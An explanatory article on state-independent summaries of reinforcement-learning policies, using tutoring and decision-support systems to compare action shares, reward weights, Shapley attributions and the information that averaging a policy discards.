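# Summarising what a reinforcement-learning policy prefers, independently of its current state

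## What a state-independent summary of a policy is

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. A state-independent summary describes that rule without referring to the current situation. Two examples are "this tutoring program gives a hint about half the time" and "this program gives far more weight to solving today's exercise than to remembering the method next week". A student could read either one before starting, but couldn't use it to predict when a hint will come.

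Such summaries matter most for advisory systems, whose actions are recommendations or support that people may accept or reject. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a science tutor that picks the help students see after a wrong answer. Its policies support thousands of students a day. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained policies that choose whether a person making a decision sees an AI's recommendation with its explanation, the explanation alone, a button that reveals both, or nothing.

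### A tutor with two actions

A program that follows a student through a set of arithmetic problems illustrates the basic concepts. After each wrong answer, its two possible *actions* are to show a hint or stay silent. The *state* is the information about the current situation that the policy receives. Here, it is only whether the student is stuck (has no workable idea) or close (has the right method but made a slip somewhere).

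The *reward* is the number that scores what happens next. Suppose the designers care about two outcomes, whether the student solves this problem on the next try and whether the student solves a similar one unaided a week later. They give the first outcome a weight *w* and the second the rest:

$$r = w \cdot (\text{solved now}) + (1 - w) \cdot (\text{solved later})$$

Each outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The later result arrives long after the hint, so the designers have to credit it back to the action that came before it. (Buçinca and colleagues did the same with the results of a later test.) Suppose also that hints have these effects, in invented numbers:

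| Student | Action | Chance of solving now | Chance of solving later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Hint | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Stuck | Silence | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Close | Hint | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Close | Silence | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A hint helps a stuck student today, but it takes away the struggle that would have taught them something. The same hint distracts a student who has nearly solved the problem, though it explains a principle that will be useful next week.

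The last concept is the *Q-value*: the total future reward to expect after taking an action in a state and then following the policy. In the standard notation, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also uses, *s* is the state, *a* the action and π the policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a \,\right]$$

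The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards from later steps. With γ = 0, only the reward credited to the present action counts, and the tutor's Q-values are weighted averages of the last two columns of the table. If *w* is 0.9, a hint to a stuck student has a Q-value of 0.66 and silence has 0.23. For a student who is close, a hint has 0.795 and silence has 0.87. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value therefore gives the stuck student a hint and stays silent with the student who is close.

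Real tutoring programs work the same way but are more complex. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat companion for children of roughly 9 to 12 who were learning about volume. When a child sent a message, the program chose between a direct hint, a guiding prompt, general encouragement and a bare acknowledgment (a smiley). Its state was eight numbers: the child's grade, pretest score and maths anxiety, the step of the task, the failed attempts so far, and three scores that other software computed from the child's last message. This policy chose partly at random, so the same child in the same state could get a hint one time and encouragement another.

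### Two senses of "preference"

A summary of what the two-action tutor prefers can report either what it tends to do or what it appears to value. What it tends to do is measured by the *action share*, the proportion of states, or of visits to states, in which the policy chooses a given action. What it appears to value is the set of weights on outcomes that would account for its choices, and using the word "value" this way doesn't require that software wants anything. The two answers can easily differ for a policy, although in everyday talk about people we often treat them as the same, as when we assume that someone who keeps ordering fish likes fish.

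Suppose two tutors each make half their visits to stuck students and half to close ones. Tutor A has *w* = 0.9, which puts nearly all the weight on today's problem, and it gives hints to stuck students but not to close ones. Tutor B has *w* = 0.1, which makes silence better for the stuck student (0.47 against 0.34) and a hint better for the close one (0.755 against 0.63), so it does the opposite. Both tutors give hints on half their visits, so their action shares are identical even though they treat every student differently.

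A tutor with equal weights, *w* = 0.5, gives hints to everyone. So as the weight moves steadily from today's success to next week's, the share of hints rises from 50% to 100%, then falls back to 50%. We therefore can't tell from a high share of hints alone whether a tutor puts more or less weight on today's success.

In the reverse case, Tutor C has the same weights as Tutor A, but its hints are so confusing that they lower the chance of success in both states. Tutor C therefore never gives a hint, and its action share for hints is zero, although what it appears to value is unchanged. Such hints exist. For one biology question about membrane proteins, Schmucker and colleagues found that 31% of students corrected their answer when they got no help. Only about 26% did so after one of the two available hints, and a list of word definitions did no better. The figure was 69% after the other hint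 and 77% after a paragraph from the lesson.

The same question shows how weights can determine which help ranks first. The paragraph was best for the immediate second try, but students who saw the good hint did better over the whole practice session (an ability score of 0.195, against 0.088 for the paragraph). The designers' chosen reward gave a weight of 0.4 to the second try and 0.6 to the ability score, which puts the hint ahead, 0.394 to 0.363. If the weight on the second try were above roughly 0.57, the paragraph would rank first. The ability estimates for this one question have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the ranking is uncertain, but weights can affect rankings in this way generally. Buçinca and colleagues trained one set of policies for the accuracy of people's immediate decisions and another for what people learned, and found that the share of states in which each kind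 of help came out on top differed between them. For participants less inclined towards effortful thinking, the policy for accuracy chose both silence and the full recommendation more often than the policy for learning, which favoured explanations without a recommendation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Feedback in Online Programming Education* (Kirouchenassamy, 2026) reports the same kind of dependence in a system for programming students, using more than 25,000 logged interactions. Changing the weights often changes the shares, but that doesn't mean an observer can infer the weights from the shares.

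Even knowing the policy's choice in every state would not be enough for that. Any *w* above 0.6 produces exactly Tutor A's behaviour, so an observer who sees everything Tutor A does can conclude only that *w* exceeds 0.6. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the general problem that no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish two reward functions that lead to identical behaviour. Someone who has the designers' formula avoids this problem, but the formula records what the training aimed at, and training can fall short. For example, the companion for the volume lesson was still changing noticeably from update to update when its first study ended.

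### Local and global explanations

Research on explaining learned policies distinguishes between local and global explanations, a distinction independent of the two senses of preference. A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, such as "You got a hint because you have failed this step twice", while a *global* explanation describes how the system advises in general. In a survey chapter on global explanations, Amitai and Amir define them as describing the agent's overall strategy or behaviour rather than its decision in one specific state.

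Global explanations vary in how much of the state they keep. A complete decision tree for the tutor is global and keeps every condition: the tutor gives a hint if the student is stuck and stays silent if the student is close. With a richer state, such a tree can have hundreds of branches. A conditional summary keeps just a few of them, perhaps "mostly gives hints to students who have failed twice". A state-independent summary keeps none. "Gives hints half the time" is a state-independent summary of actions, and "puts nine-tenths of the weight on today's problem" is a state-independent summary of goals.

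The literature mostly uses the terms "global explanation" and "policy summarization"; "state-independent summary" is not an established name, and a search for it will turn up little. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) says policy summarization aims to give a user a global understanding of a policy, which would cover everything in the previous paragraph. In practice, the phrase usually means something narrower. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) describes the usual method as showing people what the agent does in a selected subset of situations, typically as video clips. In Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers, 21 of the 29 entries under "policy summary" consist of sequences of behaviour or of critical states. Most published policy summaries therefore still rely on examples of particular states. Saulières also notes that researchers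 have not agreed on a taxonomy, so the same method can appear under different headings in different surveys.

### Why users and overseers want one

Most realistic policies are too large to read state by state. The policies of Buçinca and colleagues have 64 states, about as few as a useful policy can have, and a patient person could read the whole table. The science tutor's policy holds a separate choice for each of about 10,000 questions. The volume lesson's policy can't be listed even in principle, because a neural network computes its probabilities from the eight numbers, several of which vary continuously. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that this opacity limits real use, because people who don't understand how an agent works find it hard to intervene when they should or to trust that it will act reasonably.

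Users, meaning people who receive the system's advice or are subject to its decisions, have a further reason to want a state-independent summary. A local explanation can only accompany a piece of advice, but a student opening the program for the first time, or a teacher deciding whether to assign it, needs to know what to expect before it gives any. For example, a student who knows that the tutor often holds back will read a silence as part of the design, while an unprepared student may think the program is faulty or that the answer was hopeless.

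Some evidence suggests that people like explanations at this level. In the user study from *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), participants preferred explanations of the strategy to explanations of a single action. However, the task was simple enough that the best single action was usually obvious, which may have made explaining it seem pointless. Participants also preferred ample information, which doesn't support one-sentence summaries. Liking an explanation also doesn't guarantee understanding the system. Admoni and colleagues cite several experiments in which people given explanations still struggled to form an accurate picture of how an agent behaves.

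Overseers, the people or bodies that approve, audit or correct a system, mostly have to judge it before anyone uses it. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* makes this case for driving and medicine, where safety requires that someone can inspect a learned policy before deployment. Learning from stored records helps because it produces a finished policy that people can examine before users are exposed to its experiments, as Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. For an overseer, the summary of goals is often the more useful of the two, because it puts design decisions in a form that a committee can debate. Ruan and colleagues gave their companion one point for each of eight test items on which a child improved and a bonus of 0.1 whenever the child marked a reply as helpful. They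 deducted 0.013 for every hint and 8 if the child quit. The deduction for one child quitting therefore equals the largest possible gain on the test, or the deduction for about 600 hints. A school board could reasonably object to those ratios without looking at any states.

The main difficulty is that a policy is meant to respond to its state, and the summary leaves the state out. The accuracy policies of Buçinca and colleagues tended to show the AI's recommendation when the AI was right and nothing when it was wrong. (The researchers told the policies whether the AI was right, whereas a working system would need to estimate its uncertainty.) The action shares for those policies show a mixture of recommendations and no help, but omit the rule that made the mixture useful. How much this matters varies by system. In the science tutor, the lesson paragraph was the most frequent choice for every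 type of biology question, so "usually shows a paragraph" is a true summary. But when Schmucker and colleagues compared the policy with one that always shows the paragraph, students' estimated success on the second try was 67.3% with the original policy and 61.5% with the paragraph alone. The policy gained those six points by using only which question the student had got wrong. Adding facts about the individual student, such as ability or response time, often helped too little to beat a policy that gives everyone the same help on a given question.

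## Counting the policy's choices across states

The most direct way to summarise a policy is to go through its states, write down what it does in each one, and average. For the two-action tutor, the result is "hint 50%, silence 50%". The arithmetic is easy, but whoever does it makes several decisions along the way, and some of them change the answer a lot. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the question. "How often will students see a hint?" and "In what share of situations does the tutor prefer a hint?" sound alike but can have very different answers.
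2. Choose the states. A small policy allows a count of all of them. For a neural network with continuous inputs, someone has to draw a sample, usually from records of use.
3. Choose the state weighting, meaning how much each state counts. The usual options are to count every state once or to count each state as often as the policy visits it.
4. Record what the policy does in each state, either just the action it ranks first or the probabilities of all its actions.
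5. Average the records, using the weights.
6. Report the uncertainty, meaning how far the shares would move if the designers had collected data from different people or run the training again.

If *d*(*s*) is the weight of state *s*, and the weights add up to 1, the averaging step is

$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \sum_{s} d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The result, π̄, is called the average policy, and a program could run it. It would choose each action with the same probability in every state, so the tutor's average policy would toss a coin after each wrong answer. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give a reason to prefer this average to other short descriptions of the policy. No other rule that ignores the state is closer to the original policy when states are weighted by visits and distance is measured by the squared difference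 in action probabilities. The average policy may still differ greatly from the original, as the next section discusses.

### Four kinds of support in 64 states

Buçinca and colleagues, in the paper they published in August 2026, applied this kind of counting to the four kinds of support that their policies choose between. The people receiving the support had to decide which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. The policy's state had five parts:

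- whether the user scored high or low on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking
- which of four considerations decided the question (intensity, goal, safety or medical condition)
- whether the AI's recommendation was correct
- how well the user had done so far on questions about that consideration
- how well the user had done on three opening questions without help

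The consideration has four possible values and each of the other four variables has two, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.

The training data came from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with a kind of support chosen more or less at random, plus nine without any. The researchers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action and corrects the entries one observation at a time:

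$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

*s′* is the next state and α sets the size of the correction. For the accuracy policies, γ was 0 and the reward was 1 for a correct answer, so each entry is close to the proportion of people's answers that were correct in that state with that support. For the learning policies, γ was 0.99 and the reward came from later test questions. After 200 passes through the data, the finished policy takes the action with the highest entry in each state.

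The researchers then charted the percentage of states in which each kind of support was the top action, with a separate chart for each objective and need-for-cognition group. They gave every state equal weight and counted only its top action. In the learning policies, explanations alone and support on demand (the button that reveals the advice) were top actions more often for people low in need for cognition than for people high in it. In the accuracy policies, no assistance was the top action in close to half the states.

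The bars also depend on how the designers divide up the actions. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy policy for the high group clearly favoured no assistance, while the one for the low group was split between no assistance and support on demand. But in the training data, people in the low group clicked to see the on-demand advice only 21% of the time, against 52% in the high group. Support on demand therefore usually amounted to no assistance for the low group, so the charts make the two groups' treatment look more different than it was in practice.

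### Could the difference be chance?

Two charts learned from different people will differ somewhat by chance, even if the groups are alike. Buçinca and colleagues therefore ran a randomization test. They randomly assigned the participants to "high" and "low" 1,000 times, each time relearning the policies and measuring the gap between the two charts with a chi-squared statistic, which is larger when two sets of counts differ more. For the learning objective, the real groups gave a chi-squared of 25.16, and only 0.2% of the random groupings exceeded it (p = .002). For accuracy, the value was 5.54, and about a tenth of the random groupings exceeded it (p = .10). So the groups probably get different support under the learning policies. For accuracy, the evidence is inconclusive, and the policies may still differ.

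Each group has 32 of the 64 states, so a comparison of their top actions should involve 64 choices, but the paper gives N = 128 without explanation. Perhaps the researchers counted each choice twice, or perhaps each group's policy had an entry for all 64 states, including the 32 that describe people in the other group. If they counted twice, the chi-squared values are also twice what they should be, because the statistic grows in proportion to the count when the percentages stay the same. The corrected values would be 12.58 and 2.77. The p-values would not change, since double counting would also have doubled the statistic for every random grouping.

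The test doesn't cover the difference between objectives. The accuracy and learning policies come from the same participants, which rules out an ordinary chi-squared test, so the researchers only describe how those charts differ. The test also doesn't give a margin of error for any single bar, which would be useful because there are few answers for each pair of state and action. The 142 people gave 3,408 answers with support, spread over 256 pairs, or about 13 per pair. The AI was wrong in only a quarter of those questions, so the half of the table that covers its mistakes has fewer than seven answers per pair on average. No assistance has even fewer, because the researchers deliberately sampled it less often. With seven right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of a success rate can be almost 20 percentage points, so some of the top actions in that half of the table are probably due to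 chance. A share that combines many states is steadier than the result for any one state. A simple way to estimate its margin of error is to draw 142 participants from the original 142 with repeats allowed, retrain the policy, recount its choices, and measure how much the bars vary over a few hundred repetitions.

Policies that keep learning during use are subject to another source of chance, because they choose partly at random and then learn from the results of those choices. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, examine this in HeartSteps, a trial with 91 users in which an app decided five times a day whether to send a suggestion to be active. For one user, the algorithm mostly forecast a benefit from suggestions at times of day when the user's recent step counts had been steady, and mostly forecast harm when they had been variable. To test whether such a pattern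 shows that the app has learned when the user is receptive, Ghosh and colleagues simulate users for whom the feature makes no difference, rerun the algorithm on them, and check how often an equally striking pattern appears.

Even a reliable difference in shares doesn't show that the policy's choices are good. Buçinca and colleagues tested that separately, in experiments with 316 and 964 people. In both, people supported by the accuracy policy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger experiment, they also did better than people who always saw an explanation alone or who got support at random. The evidence of benefit is weaker for the learning policies, even though their chart shows the clearer group difference. They beat the accuracy policies on learning only in the smaller experiment, and only for people low in need for cognition.

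### Counting states and counting visits

Tutor A, which gives hints only to stuck students, has two states, so a hint is the top action in 50% of them. If a strong class uses the program and 10% of its wrong answers come from stuck students, the class sees a hint after 10% of its wrong answers. In a weaker class, where stuck students give 80% of the wrong answers, the figure is 80%. The policy is the same in both classes, and all three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. A student who wants to know what to expect needs the visit count for a class like their own.

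Counts of states also depend on how finely the designers divided the situations. If they split "close" into sign errors, copying errors and arithmetic slips, Tutor A has four states and ranks a hint highest in one of them. The hint's share of states drops from a half to a quarter, although every student gets the same treatment as before. Its share of visits in the strong class is still a tenth.

The policies of Buçinca and colleagues show this gap. The AI is wrong in half of the 64 states, but it was wrong in only 6 of the 21 supported questions in the first experiment and 4 of the 15 in the second. If an accuracy policy withheld assistance in exactly the states where the AI was wrong, the chart would show no assistance at 50%, but participants would have gone without assistance in only 29% of supported questions in the first experiment and 27% in the second. The real policies didn't follow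 this rule exactly, but anyone who read the bars as a forecast of what users would see would have overestimated how often the system gives no assistance. Published figures can be of either kind (a later section, on strategies that change as an interaction proceeds, describes a table of recommendation rates for a network-game planner), so it's worth checking whether a percentage is of states or of the situations users met.

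Equal weighting is still useful for an overseer who is checking how a policy handles unusual cases and may not want routine ones to swamp them. Visit weighting is complicated by the policy's influence on which states it visits. In the exercise task, the state includes how well the person has done so far, so a policy that helps people answer correctly will visit more states in which the person has done well. If two policies are each weighted by their own visits, their shares can differ because they choose differently or because they face different situations. Applying one fixed set of weights to both removes the second cause. Training records don't solve the problem by themselves, since they reflect the visits of whatever policy was running when the designers collected them.

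### What a count of top actions hides

Suppose a tutor gives a hint with probability 0.55 in every state. A hint is its most likely action everywhere, so counting the top action in each state gives hints a share of 100%, although students get them only 55% of the time. For policies that choose partly at random, such as the companion for the volume lesson, the full probabilities are the right thing to record.

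A policy that always takes its top action has no action probabilities to compare, but it does have Q-values. The gaps between them can matter as much as the ranking, because a small error can reverse a preference that rests on a small gap. For Tutor A, a hint beats silence by 0.43 when a student is stuck, but silence beats a hint by only 0.075 when a student is close. The count treats these preferences as equally strong. If the designers had underestimated the value of a hint to students who are close by 0.08, a corrected policy would give hints to everyone, and the share of hints would rise from 50% to 100%.

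In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) present PolicyExplainer, an interface that shows both kinds of information. They designed it for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated taxi, a box-carrying robot and a program that recommends HIV drugs. Its first panel is a bar chart of how often the policy takes each action, and users can point at a bar to see the exact value. A second bar chart does the same for rewards. If the state is continuous, the interface uses a selection of the most important states, so users should probably read the bars as shares of that selection rather than of all the states the policy might encounter.

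Next to the bar charts is a map of the states, coloured by chosen action, and a list that ranks the states by *criticality*. This is the gap between the best action's Q-value and the average over all *N* actions:

$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

The taxi example shows why the ranking is useful. In one state, the passenger and the destination both lie to the south, so driving south is the best action. But it is only slightly better than driving north or east, because the taxi can turn round and come back in a few moves. In the bar chart, that state adds as much to "move south" as one where a wrong turn would be disastrous. For Tutor A, criticality is 0.215 for stuck students and 0.0375 for close ones. If criticality supplied the weights *d*(*s*), the share of hints would be 85%. That figure reasonably describes what the tutor does when its choice matters, but it is a poor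 guide to how many hints to expect.

Another way to handle small margins is to count every action that is good enough. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, train policies that return a set of near-equivalent actions and leave the final choice to a doctor or patient. They do this because medical systems often learn from survival alone. Two doses may be about equally good at keeping a patient alive, while the larger one has severe side effects that the reward ignores. An action qualifies if its value is within a chosen percentage of the best achievable in that state. They prefer a percentage to a fixed amount because a loss that a healthy patient can tolerate might be devastating for a sick one.

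With a margin of 10%, a hint is acceptable in both of Tutor A's states, while silence is acceptable in only one. The summary changes from "hints half the time" to "a hint is always a reasonable choice, and silence is reasonable only for students who are close", which is more useful to a teacher who can overrule the program. The shares no longer add up to 100%, because more than one action can be acceptable in the same state. The calculation is easy for the tutor because only the immediate reward counts. Where choices affect later states, small losses accumulate, so Tang and colleagues' algorithm evaluates each action by assuming that every later choice will be the worst one still allowed.

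### Averaging the influence of features

Action shares don't show which parts of the state the policy responds to. Averaging each feature's influence on each choice over all states doesn't show this either if the most obvious weighting is used, because the average is then always zero.

Beechey and colleagues measure influence with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features and the result is the probability of an action. Imagine revealing the features of a state one at a time. While some are hidden, the best guess at the action's probability is its average over visits to all the states that match what is already known. A feature's contribution, written φ, is the change in this guess when the feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could appear. With nothing revealed,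 the guess is just the average policy, weighted by visits. The contributions therefore account for the whole distance between the average policy and the actual one:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \bar{\pi}(a) + \sum_i \phi_i(s,a)$$

Their example is a car that meets two road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and says 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the next, the sign points left and says 2 miles, and the car turns left. Each junction accounts for half the visits, so the average policy turns right with probability 0.5. These are the contributions to turning right:

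| Junction | Chance of turning right | From direction | From distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average over visits | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The signs determine every turn the car makes, but their average contribution is zero. Beechey and colleagues proved that this happens for every policy, action and feature when states are weighted by how often the policy visits them. Whichever features are already known, the guesses average, over all visits, to the action's overall share. Revealing one more feature moves individual guesses up or down but can't change their average, so the changes cancel. The same happens with uneven weights for Tutor A in the strong class. Learning that a student is stuck raises the chance of a hint by 0.9, on a tenth of visits. Learning that a student is close lowers it by 0.1, on the other nine-tenths.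 The average contribution is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, even though this is the only feature the tutor uses.

Changing the weighting changes the average but doesn't necessarily make it informative. If both of the tutor's states count equally, the average contribution is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = +0.4. This equals the difference between the hint's share of states (0.5) and its share of visits (0.1), so it adds no information beyond those two action shares. The usual remedy is to average the absolute values of the contributions. For the car, both features then score 0.25, and for the tutor in the strong class the single feature scores 0.18. These scores show which features matter but not the direction of their effect. Averaging separately within groups of states, for example over stuck students only, keeps the direction and gives a conditional summary. Saulières also describes studies that, instead of averaging,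 plot each feature's importance as a coloured curve over an episode.

Contributions don't have to cancel when they explain the policy's results. At the first junction, both roads to the destination are equally long, so ignoring the sign doesn't change the car's expected reward and each feature contributes 0. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Its expected reward is 9 if it can read the sign and 4 if it has to guess, and each feature gets half of the difference, 2.5. Each feature's average contribution over the two junctions is therefore 1.25. Beechey and colleagues say it's still unclear how useful such an average is, but it at least separates information that changes results from information that only changes behaviour.

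In the road-sign table, direction and distance get equal credit because either is enough to tell the junctions apart. They would get equal credit even if the car's program never read the distance. Contributions computed this way measure how well a feature predicts the policy's choice, which can differ from how much the policy uses that feature. For example, a tutor that never looks at a student's age could still show an influence of age if younger students are more often stuck. An overseer who needs to know whether a policy uses a sensitive feature could replace hidden features with values drawn independently of the known ones, which gives any feature the policy ignores a contribution of zero. But this can create impossible states, such as a sign combination that appears nowhere on the map, and a policy's response to those may mean very little.

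Exact contributions also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature. A small Minesweeper board with 16 squares has 65,536 combinations and about 175,000 states, and Beechey and colleagues treat it as roughly the limit of exact calculation. Larger policies need estimates, which are the subject of *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *ReShap* (2026) uses the same kind of attributions to convert a trained policy into a simpler one that people can read. It keeps the state in the description, so positive and negative effects are not averaged together.

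## Measuring what the average leaves out

Two policies can have the same average action probabilities even though one depends heavily on the state and the other ignores it. Suppose there are two equally common states and two actions, A and B. The first policy chooses A 90% of the time in one state and 10% of the time in the other, so it averages 50% A and 50% B. The second policy chooses each action half the time in both states, so it has the same average. The average describes the second policy completely, because knowing the state doesn't help predict its action. For the first policy, someone who knows the state can predict the action correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who knows only the average. The information lost by averaging is the mutual information between state and action, which is about 0.53 bits per choice for the first policy and zero for the second.

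### Divergence and mutual information

A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. *Entropy* extends the idea to any set of probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

A choice that goes 50/50 has an entropy of 1 bit, one that goes 90/10 has 0.469 bits, and one that always goes the same way has 0 bits. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out what happened.

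The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly a forecast *q* fits the actual probabilities *p*. For each action, divide the actual probability by the forecast one and take the logarithm. Then average the results according to how often each action really occurs:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. In the state where the policy chooses A 90% of the time, a 50/50 forecast has a divergence of 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), which is 0.763 − 0.232, or 0.531 bits. The other state, where the probabilities are reversed, gives the same figure. The divergence is infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to an action the policy sometimes takes. This is harsh, but ruling out such an action is arguably worse than getting a percentage wrong.

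The *mutual information* between state and action is the average of these divergences over all states, with the average policy π̄ as the forecast and *d*(*s*) as the state weighting:

$$I(S;A) = \sum_s d(s)\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\bar{\pi}\big) = H(\bar{\pi}) - H(A \mid S)$$

The last expression is often the easier one to work with, and *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* (Malloy, Sims and colleagues, 2020) uses it to compute the quantity for robot controllers. *H*(*A*|*S*) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the state is known. In the example, 1 − 0.469 again gives 0.531. For the coin-tosser, the result is 1 − 1 = 0.

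If a policy always takes its top action, the state determines the action, so the loss equals the entropy of the action shares. Shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% give a loss of 1.75 bits, out of a possible 2 for four actions. For such a policy, the more evenly the shares are spread, the less useful the bar chart is for predicting a particular choice.

A policy that chooses partly at random can have a varied bar chart for either reason, and the difference matters in practice. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes become much like the coin-tosser. Their written reasoning varies when they get the same input several times, but hardly changes when the input does. Entropy, which developers often use to monitor training, can stay high throughout. The researchers instead measured how probable each piece of reasoning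 was given its own input and given the other inputs in the batch. If the reasoning ignores the input, these probabilities identify the right input out of 64 only 1.6% of the time. One measure of this kind had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the models' final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

### Why no other single distribution does better

Someone might hope to lose less by choosing a cleverer summary than the average. Let *q* be any set of action probabilities that doesn't vary with the state. In every state, the logarithm in its divergence splits in two:

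$$\log_2\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{q(a)} = \log_2\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\bar{\pi}(a)} + \log_2\frac{\bar{\pi}(a)}{q(a)}$$

Now average both parts over actions and states. The first becomes the mutual information, by definition. The second contains no state, and averaging π(*a*|*s*) over the states gives π̄(*a*), so it becomes the divergence of *q* from the average policy:

$$\sum_s d(s)\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q\big) = I(S;A) + D(\bar{\pi}\,\|\,q)$$

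Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals π̄ and positive otherwise. The average policy is therefore the closest state-independent description, and its error equals the mutual information. If a summary of the example policy gave 70/30 instead of 50/50, its error would be 0.657 bits, of which 0.531 is unavoidable and 0.126 comes from stating the wrong shares.

This is an old result in information theory. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) applies it to reinforcement learning, weighting states by how often the policy visits them. The result also holds when the state is a prompt and the action is a whole written answer, and *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) uses it this way for language models.

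Beechey and colleagues show that the average is also best on squared differences, so the case for choosing it depends less on one way of measuring distance. But it isn't best on every measure. In the strong class, where Tutor A gives hints after 10% of wrong answers, the rule "never gives a hint" matches the tutor's choice 90% of the time. Drawing at random from the average policy matches only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). However, the rule would lead students to expect no hints at all.

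### Recovering information with conditions

If the average loses too much, the obvious repair is to keep part of the state. Let *T* be the condition to keep and *S* the rest of the state. The chain rule divides the total loss between them:

$$I(S,T;A) = I(T;A) + I(S;A \mid T)$$

The left side is the information lost by a summary with no conditions. Keeping *T* recovers *I*(*T*;*A*) of it, and the conditional summary still loses *I*(*S*;*A*|*T*). The rule follows from splitting the total drop in entropy, from *H*(*A*) to *H*(*A*|*S*,*T*), at the intermediate value *H*(*A*|*T*). *T* can be anything that varies between choices, including the round number, which matters for the planner described in the next section, whose advice shifts over the rounds of a game.

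The best summary for a given value of *T* is again an average, taken over the visits that share that value. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) derived this in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* for "default policies", simplified rules that learn alongside the main policy but receive only part of its information. In some of their tasks, a simulated body has to walk to a goal, and the default policy receives the body's position but not the goal. How the body walks depends much more on its position than on the goal, so the default policy can still describe most of the movement. They also showed that the divergence from any such rule is at least *I*(*S*;*A*|*T*), so a poorly fitted conditional summary makes the loss look larger than it has to be.

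Suppose a tutor's chance of giving a hint depends on whether the student is stuck and on whether the session is in its first or second half, and that all four combinations are equally common:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Close | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average is 50% hints, and these are the losses for each possible summary:

| Conditions kept | Rows in the summary | Bits recovered | Bits still lost |
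|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Half of the session | 2 | 0.029 | 0.296 |
| Stuck or close | 2 | 0.278 | 0.047 |
| Both | 4 | 0.325 | 0 |

Recording whether each student is stuck or close to a solution recovers 86% of the loss and adds only one row to the summary, which becomes "gives hints to 80% of stuck students and 20% of those who are close". The full table still leaves 0.675 bits of uncertainty about each choice because the tutor's choices are partly random, and no description of the state could remove that uncertainty.

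This suggests a procedure for building a conditional summary:

1. Compute the total loss with no conditions. If it is close to zero, stop, because the action shares already describe the policy.
2. For each candidate condition, group the visits by its value, average the policy within each group, and compute how much of the loss this recovers.
3. Keep the condition that recovers the most.
4. Repeat the comparison for the remaining candidates, with the kept condition in place. The old figures won't do. In the example, the half of the session recovers 0.029 bits by itself but 0.047 once "stuck or close" is in the summary.
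5. Stop when the best remaining candidate adds little, or when the table grows too long for its readers.

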